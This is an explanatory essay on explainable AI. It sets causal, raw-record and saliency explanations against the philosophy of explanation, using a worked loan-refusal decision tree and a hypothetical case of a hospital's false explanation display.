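# Causal, Raw and Saliency-Based Explanations of AI Models: What Each Is and Whom It Serves

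## Three kinds of explanation and the people who ask for them

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is research that tries to make the behaviour of AI models understandable to people. The demand comes mostly from places where a model's output changes someone's life, as when a lender turns down an application, hospital software flags a scan, or a judge consults a risk score before setting bail. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, by Preece, Harborne and colleagues, traces the problem back to the expert systems of the late 1970s and early 1980s, which applied explicit rules to imitate specialists in medicine or geology. The systems' builders soon found that they needed explanations for two separate purposes, testing the systems and winning users' trust.

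The field still has no agreed vocabulary. When a House of Lords committee took evidence on AI in 2017, its witnesses used "transparency", "interpretability" and "explainability" in so many different ways that the committee chose a fourth word, "intelligibility". Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that the use of these terms has become no more consistent since.

### Models, features, weights and outputs

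A model takes in a description of a case and returns a result. The separate items in the description are the model's input features. On a loan form, these might be income and debt. Boge, in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, gives the examples of pixels in an image and amino acids in a protein. A language model's input and output are both text.

A model computes its output from its input using parameters, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well on its examples. Many parameters are weights, which set how strongly one quantity counts towards another. The simplest case is a scoring formula, which multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the products. A neural network repeats that kind of sum in many layers, each using the results of the one before, and a large network has billions of weights. Nobody can tell what one of these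 weights contributed to a decision just by looking at it.

The output is whatever the system returns or does. Examples in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), include the approval or denial of a loan, a list of recommended films and the steering of an automated car.

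People may want an explanation of one output or of the whole model. Researchers call an answer to "Why did the lender refuse this application?" a local explanation, because it concerns one output. An answer to "How does the lender's model treat people on low incomes?" is a global explanation, because it concerns every case the model might receive. Having one does not guarantee having the other. Mittelstadt points out in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* that a single critically influential feature may be enough to explain one output, whereas a person can follow a model's entire logic only if the model is fairly simple. Conversely, a correct summary of how the model generally behaves may not explain an unusual refusal.

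### Causal explanations, raw records and saliency explanations

A causal explanation identifies what made a difference to the output, so that changing it would have changed the output. Suppose the power in a kitchen cuts out when someone switches on the kettle while an electric heater is running. "The two together overloaded the circuit" is a causal explanation, and if it is right, the kettle will work once someone unplugs the heater and resets the breaker. For AI models, the best-known form is the counterfactual explanation, which describes a small change to the input that would have led to a different output. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) gives the example of a loan that the lender would have approved if the applicant's income had been $5,000 higher. Philosophers disagree about what else a good explanation needs.

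A raw record is a complete, unfiltered account of a decision. It might be the path through a decision tree, a formula with an applicant's numbers filled in, a log of every step, or the full reasoning trace a language model writes while working towards an answer. A supermarket receipt is a raw record of a bill. It lists every item and price, but a shopper surprised by the total still has to search for the item responsible.

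Expert systems had this problem. They worked by explicit rules, so their builders could easily print a trace of the rules that had fired, but Preece and colleagues report that developers often found the traces hard to interpret and end users found them largely unintelligible. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, suggests that such output should have been called "knowledge verbalization" instead of explanation. Records are still useful even if nobody finds them readable. Mittelstadt notes that nobody can compute an explanation of a decision afterwards without the right data from the time it was made.

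A saliency explanation is a display or list that scores parts of the input by how much they appear to matter to the output. It is like the highlighting in a second-hand textbook, which presumably marks what mattered to the previous owner but does not show what they made of it. Preece and colleagues give an example from a traffic camera, in which red patches mark the regions of the image that counted most towards the label "congested". For a loan form, the display would more likely be a list with one number for each feature, which is how *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) defines feature attribution.

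The definition includes the words "appear to" because, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), most attribution methods measure association relative to a chosen set of reference cases. Their scores have a causal meaning only under assumptions that people rarely state and that are true even less often.

These categories are provisional, and one explanation can belong to more than one of them. For example, a list of features scored by changing each feature in turn and observing the output is a saliency display backed by causal evidence. Zhong makes a similar point about hybrid methods, which can have several valid labels.

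Other typologies sort explanations by other criteria, and NIST's attempt shows how hard it is to choose a criterion. The draft that NIST opened for comment in 2020 listed five types of explanation: user benefit, societal acceptance, regulatory and compliance, system development, and owner benefit. IEEE (2020), the engineers' professional body, objected that the types were "overlapping and inexhaustive" and their definitions circular, with user benefit defined as informing the user and owner benefit as benefiting the owner. It proposed sorting by subject matter instead, into explanations of a decision's rationale, of who is responsible, of the data, of safety and of impact. Mittelstadt reports nearly the same list, with fairness added, from the UK Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute. In the final version, Phillips and colleagues describe explanations by their purpose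 and style (level of detail, degree of interaction and format), although the abstract still refers to "five categories of explanation".

None of these schemes separates causal explanations, raw records and saliency explanations. A bank could answer a regulator with a log, a chart of feature scores or a set of counterfactuals, and all three would have fallen under regulation and compliance in NIST's draft. But they support different inferences. A regulator who has a sound causal explanation knows something about what would have happened to a different applicant, while a regulator who has only the feature scores may not.

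### Three questions inside "why?"

People use "why" to ask different kinds of question about a loan decision, and an answer to one can easily be mistaken for an answer to another. "Why did the model refuse this application?" is about the model. "Why do people who miss payments default more often?" is about borrowers. "Why is it right to refuse?" is a request to justify the decision.

XAI methods address the question about the model. Boge stresses that their target is a class of models, not a phenomenon in the world. Even within a single technique, explaining the model can differ from explaining the phenomenon. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) studied Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the input features. They found that users must choose between a version that is faithful to the model and one that is faithful to the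 patterns in the data. The first did better on credit risk and the second on biological discovery, as one would expect, since a loan applicant is affected by the model's prediction and a biologist wants to understand the organism.

Understanding a phenomenon through a model takes different evidence from understanding the model itself. Sullivan (2022) argues that understanding a phenomenon through a neural network is limited mainly by a lack of scientific evidence for the link between the two, not by the network's complexity. As Jensen (2026) summarises the view in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, the model offers only an account of how the phenomenon could come about until someone reduces the uncertainty about this link. For example, an explanation may correctly show that a lender's model relies heavily on missed payments without showing why borrowers default.

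Someone who asks for a defence of a decision wants a justification, meaning reasons why the decision is right rather than the causes that produced it. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, observes that a justification need not describe how the decision was actually made. Legal writers draw a similar distinction, though *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats explanation as one part of justification. A description of the decision-making process is not a justification either. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, argue that XAI methods do not supply good reasons of this kind. A method may show that a model gives some feature a large weight. The feature has that weight because it helped the model produce accurate results in training, and the reasons behind that have to come from the people who trained the model.

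Huang and Grote use "justification" more broadly, to mean whether anyone should be using the model at all. It has an epistemic part, which concerns reliability, and a moral part, which includes fairness and legitimacy. In their view, it is up to experts to establish reliability from the model's overall track record, so an explanation of a single refusal does little to show whether the model is reliable.

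An explanation can accurately describe how a model reached a bad decision, so Phillips and colleagues distinguish explanation accuracy from decision accuracy. Explanation accuracy is more commonly called faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches how the model produced its output. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to its reader, and a false explanation can be very plausible.

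### The refused loan

We can compare the kinds of explanation by applying each to the same small example. A lender refuses an application if the applicant has two or more missed payments, or if income is below 30,000 and debt is above 10,000. Everyone else gets the loan.

The lender's model is a decision tree, which sorts each case by a series of yes-or-no tests. The test at the root is whether income is below 30. For applicants on the low-income side, the next test is whether they have two or more missed payments; if they do not, a further test checks whether debt is above 10. On the high-income side there is only the test for missed payments. That gives five routes through the tree:

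| Income below 30? | Two or more missed payments? | Debt above 10? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Not tested | Refuse |
| Yes | No | Yes | Refuse |
| Yes | No | No | Approve |
| No | Yes | Not tested | Refuse |
| No | No | Not tested | Approve |

A lender refuses a loan to Ana, who has an income of 25, a debt of 12 and two missed payments. A comparison applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 5 and no missed payments gets the loan.

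The tree's parameters are the cut-off values in its tests, not weights. Phillips and colleagues class decision trees as self-interpretable, meaning that a person can read the model itself. Real lenders often use models that are harder to read. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a lender whose system estimates the applicant's chance of default. The lender then adjusts the amount, the interest rate and the other terms, or declines to lend. A model as small as Ana's has the advantage that anyone can check an explanation of it by hand.

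### Who asks, and what they have to decide

Tomsett and colleagues start from the view that anyone who asks whether a system is interpretable should also ask to whom. They distinguish six roles people can have in relation to a machine learning system, and work through a loan application as one of their scenarios.

| Role | In the loan scenario | What they have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Creators | The lender's own developers, or an outside firm | What to change in the system |
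| Operators | Customer-facing staff | What to enter, and what to pass on |
| Executors | Senior staff who set the lender's policy | Whether and how to act on the output |
| Decision-subjects | The applicant | Whether to accept the decision, challenge it, or change something and apply again |
| Data-subjects | Earlier applicants whose data went into training | Whether to ask the lender to delete their data |
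| Examiners | Regulators and the financial ombudsman | Whether the system complies with the rules, and what to require if it does not |

Four audiences are enough for most purposes. From here on, "operator" means anyone who receives a model's output and decides whether to act on it, such as a doctor or a loan officer. The term combines two of the roles in the table and excludes a clerk who only reads a refusal aloud, since the clerk decides nothing. Preece and colleagues write that users of AI systems want assurance that they can trust the outputs. That assurance calls for caution, because a display can raise an operator's confidence in a decision even when it is not evidence that the decision is right.

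Affected persons are the people a model-based decision is about, such as a patient, a defendant or Ana. Huang and Grote distinguish two things they may want, recourse and contestation. Recourse means changing one's own circumstances to get a better decision next time, as when a rejected job applicant learns that one more internship would have led to an interview. Contestation means arguing that the decision was wrong and that the institution should reverse it. A lender's interests may conflict with an applicant's because, as Tomsett and colleagues note, the lender may worry that applicants who understand the system too well will game it.

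Developers build the model and have to find out what is wrong with it. Auditors, who here include regulators and investigators, have to judge a system from outside, sometimes long after the disputed decision. The list omits data-subjects. They have real concerns about privacy and the use of their data, but Tomsett and colleagues point out that they do not see the system's outputs unless they also operate it, so they rarely ask why it produced a particular output.

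*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl et al., 2025) identifies almost the same four groups and estimates what each one knows. It rates developers high on technical knowledge and low on domain knowledge, and operators such as doctors and bankers the reverse. Auditors are in the middle on both, and the people subject to decisions are low on both. These estimates are rough, and *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh et al., 2021) warns against inferring people's needs from their expertise in this way. An auditor who knows little about machine learning may still want to inspect individual cases and features, a task that role-based schemes tend to reserve for developers.

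People also move between roles. Tomsett and colleagues could not agree on who the decision-maker is when a doctor uses a diagnostic system, because the doctor weighs the system's advice but the patient chooses the treatment. Such a patient is an affected person and partly an operator.

Knowing the audience is not enough to determine what will count as an explanation. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* holds that whether a text or diagram is an explanation depends on what the recipient already knows and is trying to do, so it is not a property of the text or diagram itself. *Explanation for Whom?*, a paper from a 2026 machine learning conference, describes a developer and a regulator who both read the same feature-attribution plot carefully and disagree about whether it has explained anything. Faithfulness and the other usual measures of quality cannot settle that dispute, because they assess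 the plot against the model without considering the question each reader wanted it to answer.

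## What philosophers require of an explanation

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about what an explanation has that an accurate description lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* introduces the question with the example of a field guide, which can describe a bird accurately without explaining anything about it that would interest a biologist. The same question applies to a raw record, because every line of it may be correct and the reader may still not know why the lender refused.

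### Deriving an event from laws

The modern debate starts with Carl Hempel, who held that we explain an event by showing that anyone who knew the relevant facts and laws should have expected it. The explanation is an argument with true premises and a conclusion that describes the event. At least one premise must be a law of nature, and the argument must fail without it. For example, an astronomer can explain the position of Mars by deriving it from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and their earlier positions and velocities. When the laws are statistical, Hempel required only that the premises make the event highly probable.

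Ana's refusal fits the pattern well. The lender refuses everyone with two or more missed payments, and Ana has two, so the lender refuses Ana. The lender's rule is hardly a law of nature, but the model applies it without exception. (Hempel never found a satisfactory general test for telling laws from generalisations that are true by accident.)

However, many arguments of this form explain nothing. When the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon, a flagpole of height h casts a shadow of length s = h / tan θ. At 45 degrees, a ten-metre pole casts a ten-metre shadow. We can derive the length of the shadow from the height of the pole, and that explains the shadow's length. We can also rearrange the equation as h = s × tan θ and derive the height of the pole from the length of the shadow. This second derivation uses the same laws and equally true premises, but it doesn't explain why the pole is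 ten metres tall.

The flagpole problem also arises with the loan model. Suppose the lender refuses an applicant with an income of 40. We can infer from the rule and the refusal that the applicant has missed at least two payments, since nothing else leads to a refusal at that income, but the refusal does not explain why the applicant missed them.

A derivation can also fail to explain an outcome because it relies on an irrelevant premise. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) discusses Wesley Salmon's example of a man who takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. Men who take the pills never become pregnant, so we can derive the outcome from a true generalisation, but the pills had nothing to do with it. Cases like these persuaded many philosophers that an explanation has to cite causes.

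### Causes, difference-makers and the complete record

David Lewis argues in *Philosophical Papers Volume II* that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history. In his example, an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car together caused a crash. Each of these had its own causes, so the crash's causal history also includes the building of the road and the birth of the driver's paternal grandmother. The information can be a single cause, a chain of causes or a general description of the process. It can also be negative. If a CIA man was in the room when a head of state dropped dead, "just coincidence" is explanatory because it rules out a plot.

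Almost any line of a computer log would meet this standard. Lewis accepts that explanatory information varies in value. He calls the whole truth about an event's causal history the "whole explanation", and thinks it very unlikely that anyone could ever know or convey all of it.

Peter Railton had a similar idea, which he called the ideal explanatory text. It would contain everything relevant to why the event happened, and any explanation that people actually give conveys part of it. *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (Lloyd and Anderson, 1993) quotes his test for how explanatory a statement is. The test involves someone who understands the ideal text's language and concepts but has not seen the text. The statement is explanatory to the extent that it would help this person answer questions about the text correctly. "The missed payments were enough for a refusal" would help a little.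 A printout of a billion weights contains far more information, but few people know its language well enough to answer any question with it.

A log lists what happened, but even someone who reads it fluently may not learn what depended on what, which is what a causal history describes. James Woodward bases his account of explanation on this dependence. In his view, an explanation should enable us to answer "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions, where "different" means changed by an intervention that sets one variable and leaves everything else to respond. This accounts for why a flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow but the shadow's length doesn't explain the height. Sawing two metres off the pole shortens the shadow, but shortening the shadow by shining a lamp on its tip leaves the pole as it was.

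Ana's path through the decision tree is a short raw record of every test the model ran: income below 30, yes; two or more missed payments, yes; refuse. The path does not show whether the lender would have approved the loan if Ana had missed only one payment, because the model never tested her debt. Someone with the whole tree and Ana's form can work out that the model would have gone on to the debt test, found a debt of 12, and refused anyway. The tree and the form together contain the answer to every what-if question about this decision, but the reader has to ask the question and work out the answer.

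Michael Strevens adds a way to filter out irrelevant details. We start with a causal account detailed enough to guarantee the event, then delete details or make them vaguer for as long as what remains still guarantees it. The details that remain are the ones that made the difference. For Ana, the full account might include the day she applied and the server that ran the model, and we can delete both immediately. We can also change "income of 25" to "income below 30". We can then stop at either "two or more missed payments" or "income below 30 and debt above 10", since each guarantees a refusal on its own. A raw record is the starting point for this procedure. It may contain all the difference-makers, but they are mixed with irrelevant details.

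Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, applies this line of thought to machine learning. He thinks an explanation needs both a basis in fact and a form that people can grasp, at least with training or guidance. A model's entire history, including its training data and where each component came from, could in principle answer "why this output?", but Räz denies that it would be an explanation, because nobody could grasp it. The two requirements conflict, since we usually make a long account graspable by leaving things out or distorting them.

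### What the listener contributes

For Strevens, an explanation need not be graspable, because explanatory facts exist whether or not anyone can understand them. He compares a philosopher who studies how scientists communicate to an astronomer who studies atmospheric distortion only to see the stars more clearly. On this view, a record too long to read might still contain a good explanation, and the only difficulty would be communicating it.

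Bas van Fraassen took nearly the opposite view, that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and we cannot tell whether something is an answer until we know the question. As Lloyd and Anderson set out his scheme, a why-question has three parts. The topic is the fact someone asks about, such as Ana's refusal. The contrast class is the set of alternatives they have in mind. The relevance relation determines what sort of reason they want.

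The same words can express different questions. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may mean why Adam rather than someone else, or why the apple rather than another fruit. "Why did the lender refuse Ana?" may mean why it didn't approve her, why it refused her but approved another applicant, or why it didn't offer her a smaller loan at a higher rate. The relevance relation varies too. If a father asks why the porch light is on, "because the switch is closed" is relevant if he is rewiring the house, but otherwise it is impudent.

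Van Fraassen used the relevance relation to reverse the direction of explanation in the flagpole example. In his story, a man builds a tower to a certain height so that its shadow will reach a particular terrace at sunset. Van Fraassen argued that the length of the shadow explains the height of the tower in that context. A causal theorist can reply that the builder's wish for such a shadow explained the height, and that the wish was a cause.

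Van Fraassen held that even an omniscient being would have no explanations if it had no particular interests. It would have all the information needed to answer why-questions, but no such questions would arise for it. Someone with a full log of a model's computation is in a similar position on a small scale.

The standard objection to van Fraassen's account is that it makes explanation too easy. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon asked why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day that year, and supposed that the relevance relation was astral influence. The positions of the planets then count as an answer. If context alone determines what is relevant, they argued, almost anything can explain almost anything. Lloyd and Anderson reply that van Fraassen had ruled this out. In his account, accepted science determines which factors are candidates, and the questioner's interests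 determine only which of those are relevant. Astral influence is not part of accepted science, so the right response is to reject the question. This seems a fair reading, and it makes van Fraassen less radical than he first appears.

Peter Lipton proposed that an answer to a contrastive question, which asks why one thing happened rather than another, must cite a cause of the first that has no counterpart in the events that led to the second not happening. The usual example is paresis, a late complication that only a minority of people with untreated syphilis develop. When Jones has paresis and Smith does not, Jones's syphilis explains the difference if Smith never had syphilis, but not if he did.

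Suppose Ana asks why the lender refused her but approved someone with an income of 40, a debt of 12 and no missed payments. Her debt doesn't explain the difference, because the other applicant owes the same amount. Her missed payments and low income both pass Lipton's test, though her income matters only in combination with her debt.

Contrasts can also hide objections to using the model. Räz points out that asking which change of input would flip a decision takes the model for granted. Ana's better complaint may be that the lender uses this model at all. An open question such as "Why did this happen to me?" is harder to answer, but it lets her raise that complaint.

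### How a speaker chooses which cause to state

Harding and colleagues turn these ideas about context into a formal model. They build on Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definitions of cause and explanation but drop several conditions and add a speaker who wants to help the listener. Their main example is a house fire.

A house with a thatched roof caught fire after a drought. Bob knows about the roof and the drought but has no idea which of them causes fires. He considers four possibilities equally likely: the roof alone causes fires, the drought alone does, a fire needs both, or either is enough. Bob's own roof is also thatched, and he is deciding whether to replace it. Replacing it has a payoff of 0. Keeping it has a payoff of 1 if drought alone causes fires, and −1 otherwise. Bob asks Alice, who knows that the fire needed both, why the house caught fire. She can truthfully answer "because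 the roof was thatched" or "because there was a drought".

Alice first works out what Bob would believe if he took each answer literally. The answer about the roof rules out the possibility that drought alone causes fires, and the answer about the drought rules out the possibility that the roof alone does. Either answer leaves three equally likely possibilities, so the two are equally informative.

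She then works out what Bob would do. In the model, the probability that he takes an action is proportional to exp(β × expected payoff), where β measures how reliably he picks the better option. With β set to 1, the formula gives these results:

| Alice's answer | Bob's expected payoff from keeping the roof | Chance that he replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| She says nothing | −1/2 | 62% |
| "Because there was a drought" | −1/3 | 58% |
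| "Because the roof was thatched" | −1 | 73% |

Since the fire needed both the drought and the thatch, Bob ought to replace his roof, and Alice should mention the thatch. Answering that the drought caused the fire is true, relevant and causal, but it makes Bob slightly more likely to choose wrongly than if she had said nothing.

In the last step, Alice takes the payoff Bob can expect after each answer, subtracts a penalty if the answer is long or obscure, and favours the answer with the highest result. The example depends on Bob being fallible. Harding and colleagues usually assume that listeners always choose the best option, which amounts to an infinite β. Such a listener would replace the roof after either answer, so Alice would have no reason to prefer one.

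When Alice does not know what Bob has to decide, as is often the case, in the shorter *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation* she favours whichever cause would be useful to change across many situations. Suppose that droughts are common and thatched roofs rare. If a fire needs both, changing the roof matters whenever there is a drought, which is often, while preventing a drought matters only for the few houses with thatch. So Alice cites the roof, the unusual factor. If either factor alone is enough, she cites the drought instead. Experiments have found the same two patterns in how people choose causes.

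A more sophisticated Bob also considers why Alice gave this answer and not another. In one of the paper's examples, Bob forgets Charlie's birthday, then arrives late to meet him a week later and finds him cross. Bob already knows that his lateness is part of the reason. When Alice tells him "because you were late", he learns that the forgotten birthday is not part of it, since she would otherwise have mentioned it.

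People who receive explanations of AI decisions presumably make the same kind of inference. The lender would have refused Ana on her income and debt alone. If it tells her "because you missed two payments", she will probably conclude that her income and debt were acceptable. The statement is true and cites a sufficient condition, but it may lead her to fix the wrong thing, or only part of what she needs to fix.

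### Can a false explanation be a good one?

Harding and colleagues define how good an explanation is as the payoff the listener can expect after hearing it, minus the payoff they could have expected without it. People can do well on false information, so this formula alone does not guarantee truth. Their account secures truth through a separate requirement that an explanation pick out an actual cause. The question is whether that requirement is part of what makes an explanation good, or an extra that we could sometimes do without.

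Suppose a hospital has an AI system that advises surgeons on whether to operate. Its advice is better than their own judgement, but they ignore it because they cannot see the reasons for it. The hospital then adds a display that wrongly attributes each recommendation to the shape of the tumour's edge. The model actually relies on a faint pattern across the whole scan that nobody has a name for. The surgeons find the display convincing and begin to follow the advice, and more of their patients live. We can call this a hypnotising explanation, because it changes what the surgeons do without giving them a real reason to do it.

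Realists about explanation hold that a good explanation must be true to what produced the event. Their argument runs as follows:

1. To explain an output is to help someone understand why the model produced it.
2. Nobody comes to understand this by believing a false account of what produced it.
3. The display gives the surgeons a false account of what produced the advice.
4. So the display does not explain the advice, however many lives it saves.

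*Truthful AI* (2021) states the realist premise plainly, as a basic requirement that good explanations consist of true statements. Pragmatists hold that the quality of an explanation depends on what it does for its audience. A blunt pragmatist could argue:

1. People give explanations in order to help an audience achieve some purpose.
2. An explanation is good to the extent that it serves the purpose.
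3. The purpose here is to get surgeons to act on good advice, and the display serves it.
4. So the display is a good explanation.

Few pragmatists would put it so bluntly. Van Fraassen, for example, held that accepted science restricts what counts as relevant. Lloyd and Anderson even argue that his account and a realist one built on Railton's ideal text would yield the same judgements about which requests to accept, what explanations to give and how good they are, and would differ only over what makes a relevance relation objective. The hypnotising display tests a stronger kind of pragmatism, in which whether truth matters at all depends on the purpose.

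Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, come closest to defending it. They think that explanations exist to produce understanding, and that understanding something means being able to draw the inferences one needs for some purpose. They discuss a case that is awkward for their view, adapted from Kitcher and Salmon, in which an AI system predicts that a patient will not recover from a coma and the relatives, who believe in astrology, ask why. Nyrup and Robinson accept that an account of the stars could be a good explanation if the only purpose were to help the relatives tell a coherent story about the illness. But they add that this is hardly ever the only purpose, because we normally want the story to be accurate as well. Anyone who cared only about coherence could be accused of paternalism or manipulation.

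The same reply works against the blunt pragmatist's third premise. Surgeons have to notice when the advice is wrong, not just follow it, and the display makes that harder. A surgeon who believes it will distrust good advice when the tumour's edge looks blurred and trust bad advice when the edge looks sharp. If the hospital buys a new scanner and the system gets worse, the display will be as reassuring as before, without providing evidence that the advice is right. Experiments suggest that explanations can persuade people to follow advice even when it is wrong.

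The hospital could instead have honestly shown the surgeons how often the system had been right, which would have been a good reason to follow it. The hospital needs the false display only if the surgeons would reject that reason, and it would then be using the display to manage them rather than inform them.

A display can mislead in this way without anyone intending it. *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, by Babic and colleagues, warns about methods that explain a black-box model after the fact. Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* quotes their term for the result, "ersatz understanding", a false impression of understanding the black box better. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) questions whether good results are enough and argues that what ultimately matters is the ability to explain decisions. It holds that this is possible even with opaque systems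 if people do not hand most of the decision-making over to them.

The realist has the stronger argument about this case, but pragmatists can also explain what is wrong with it, because the surgeons' purposes require true beliefs about when to trust the system. The two sides still disagree about whether truth matters for its own sake or because nearly every purpose needs it. Nyrup and Robinson prefer to leave that open. They mention the view that, for a terminally ill patient, a meaningful story about the end of life might matter more than an accurate one, and they want people to debate that as an ethical question rather than settle it by defining "explanation".

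### Simplification and deception

Pragmatists have a stronger argument against the realist's second premise. Many of the best scientific explanations contain falsehoods. The standard explanation of why compressing a gas raises its pressure treats the molecules as points with no size. The London Underground map shows the wrong distances and straightens the lines, but it is a better guide to changing trains than an accurate map would be. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) draws on the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who allows in her work on models and idealisations that an understanding of some aspects of reality may be literally false.

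Philosophers call a deliberate distortion of this kind an idealisation. If idealised models explain, then a false account can produce understanding, and the realist's second premise is too strong. Strevens offers realists a way to repair it by arguing that a good idealisation is false only about things that make no difference to the event. A physicist who treats molecules as points conveys that their size hardly matters to the pressure of a thin gas. The filter would have removed their size from the explanation anyway. The hypnotising display is different because it is false about what the surgeons asked.

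Whether a falsehood is harmless therefore depends on the question. The Underground map is a bad guide for someone deciding whether to walk between two stations. In Ana's case, the explanation "Your debt was too high for your income, and you had missed too many payments" omits the cut-offs. That is reasonable if she wants to know roughly what went wrong, but she needs the cut-offs to work out how much debt to pay off before she applies again.

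Another way to tell simplification from deception is to ask whether the explanation still works once its audience knows it is inaccurate. Passengers can learn that the map distorts distances and go on using it just as well. Surgeons who learn that someone made up the tumour's edge will stop believing the display, and it will stop working. This test identifies explanations that work only because people misunderstand them, but it can't separate deception from honest mistakes, which people also stop believing once they discover them.

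Many XAI methods fit a simple model to a complicated one and present the simple model as the explanation, but the two sometimes disagree. Räz reports that Cynthia Rudin considers such explanations necessarily wrong and recommends using models that people can read directly. He agrees when a readable model predicts equally well, as recent results suggest it often does for tabular data. When it predicts worse, he notes that choosing it also sacrifices some truth, because the simpler model captures less of the world.

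Explanations for laypeople have the same problem. If an expert gives Ana a sketch of how a complicated model works without saying where it departs from the full account, the sketch may mislead her. Listing every departure would overload her, which the sketch was meant to avoid. Räz suggests providing an expert who can tell each person which departures matter for their own goals. This seems right, but as he admits, it costs much more than a standard letter.

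### Explanations that cite no causes

Most of the accounts so far assume that explaining an event means saying something about its causes. Lewis held that particular events have no other kind of explanation. Räz disagrees, and lists structural, statistical and mathematical explanations as kinds that don't depend on causes.

Marc Lange gives a simple example of a mathematical explanation. A mother tries to share 23 strawberries equally among her three children without cutting any, but fails because 23 is not divisible by three. Her technique, patience and surroundings make no difference, and nobody else could have done it either.

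The lender can run into the same kind of obstacle. Suppose its developers want to replace the decision tree, for applicants who have no missed payments, with a scoring formula that has one weight for income and one for debt. It refuses anyone whose score falls on the wrong side of a cut-off. The developers try thousands of weights, and every version gets some applicants wrong. Three applicants are enough to show why:

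| Income | Debt | Decision under the lender's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Approve |
| 40 | 40 | Approve |
| 25 | 22.5 | Refuse |

The third applicant is exactly halfway between the other two, so any such formula gives the third applicant the average of their scores. If both scores are on the approving side of the cut-off, so is their average, and therefore no choice of weights can approve the first two and refuse the third. The developers' failure has a causal history, in which they tried particular weights in a particular order. But someone who read the whole log would not learn why they failed, because any other weights would have failed too.

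A follower of Lewis could answer that the proof still gives negative information about causal history. It rules out bad luck or a bug as the reason the developers failed, much as calling an event a coincidence rules out a plot. That is true, but it seems to leave out the most informative part, that success was impossible.

Woodward's approach can accommodate the case more easily if we keep its what-if questions but stop requiring every answer to concern causes. The proof does answer a what-if question. If the lender's rule had been to refuse anyone whose debt exceeded half their income, a scoring formula could have matched it perfectly. But the proof doesn't describe an intervention on a cause, because nobody can intervene on the fact that a midpoint gets the average score.

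Accepting mathematical explanations brings back the flagpole problem. Because no scoring formula fits, we can derive that the lender's rule does not divide applicants by a single straight line. That derivation is as sound as the proof, but the failure of the formulas does not explain why the lender has the rule it has. Causal accounts can give a reason why explanation runs in only one direction. Philosophers who accept mathematical explanations need a different reason, and they have not agreed on one.

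Some machine learning theorems raise the same issue on a larger scale. Räz discusses the result that a suitable neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as we like. This helps explain how networks can succeed at such different tasks. But Räz calls it a how-possibly explanation, because the proof constructs its networks by a method that nobody uses in practice, and so shows that a good network exists without explaining why training finds one.

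## Causal explanations from inputs to outputs

Woodward judges an explanation by whether we can learn from it what would have happened under an intervention. With an AI model, we can often carry out the intervention and see. To learn what the lender's model would have done if Ana's debt had been 10 instead of 12, we change the number on the form and run the model again.

### Interventions on inputs

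A causal model, in the formal sense, is a list of variables with an equation for each one whose value depends on the others. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, treats an intervention as an edit to this list. To set a variable X to the value x, we strike out the equation for X, write X = x in its place, and leave every other equation alone. The lender's model needs only one equation:

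refusal = 1 if missed payments ≥ 2, or if income < 30 and debt > 10; otherwise refusal = 0

Income, debt and missed payments have no equations of their own, because their values come from the application form. Setting one of them doesn't change the other two, so only the output has to be computed.

The lender can run Ana's case twice with one number changed and everything else identical, and any difference between the outputs is the effect of that change. The lender only needs to query the model, so this works for a network with billions of weights as well as for a small decision tree. Most interventions in the world can't be tested this way. An economist who wants to know whether a higher income would have kept Ana from missing payments cannot rerun her year with a different salary, and has to estimate the effect by comparing her with other people, who differ from her in many other ways.

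Many language models give different outputs to the same prompt. Someone who changes a word and gets a different answer might therefore have got it by running the original prompt again, as Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*. They instead ask how changing the prompt alters the probability that the output has some characteristic, such as toxicity, as judged by a second model. They also have to choose how to remove a word. They mostly replace it with underscores, to mark for the language model that something was there, but one could also delete it or substitute a synonym. These are different interventions and may give different answers.

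### Counterfactual explanations

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gave the standard definition of a counterfactual explanation: the model returned a score p because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned p′ if those values had been different and everything else had stayed the same.

Usually a great many changes would alter the decision, so Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest. Write x for the actual input, f for the model and y′ for the desired output. They search for the changed input x′ that solves

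arg min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is a penalty for missing the desired output, and d is the distance between the changed input and the real one. λ sets how heavy the penalty is. In practice, the search finds the best x′ for one value of λ, raises λ, and repeats until the output is close enough to y′. It uses the same kind of software that developers use to train models, but adjusts the input instead of the model's weights.

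The desired output y′ is the contrast in a why-question. If Ana asked why the lender did not offer her a smaller loan, the search would need a different y′. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) extends Halpern and Pearl's formal definition of explanation to such questions by adding Lipton's test.

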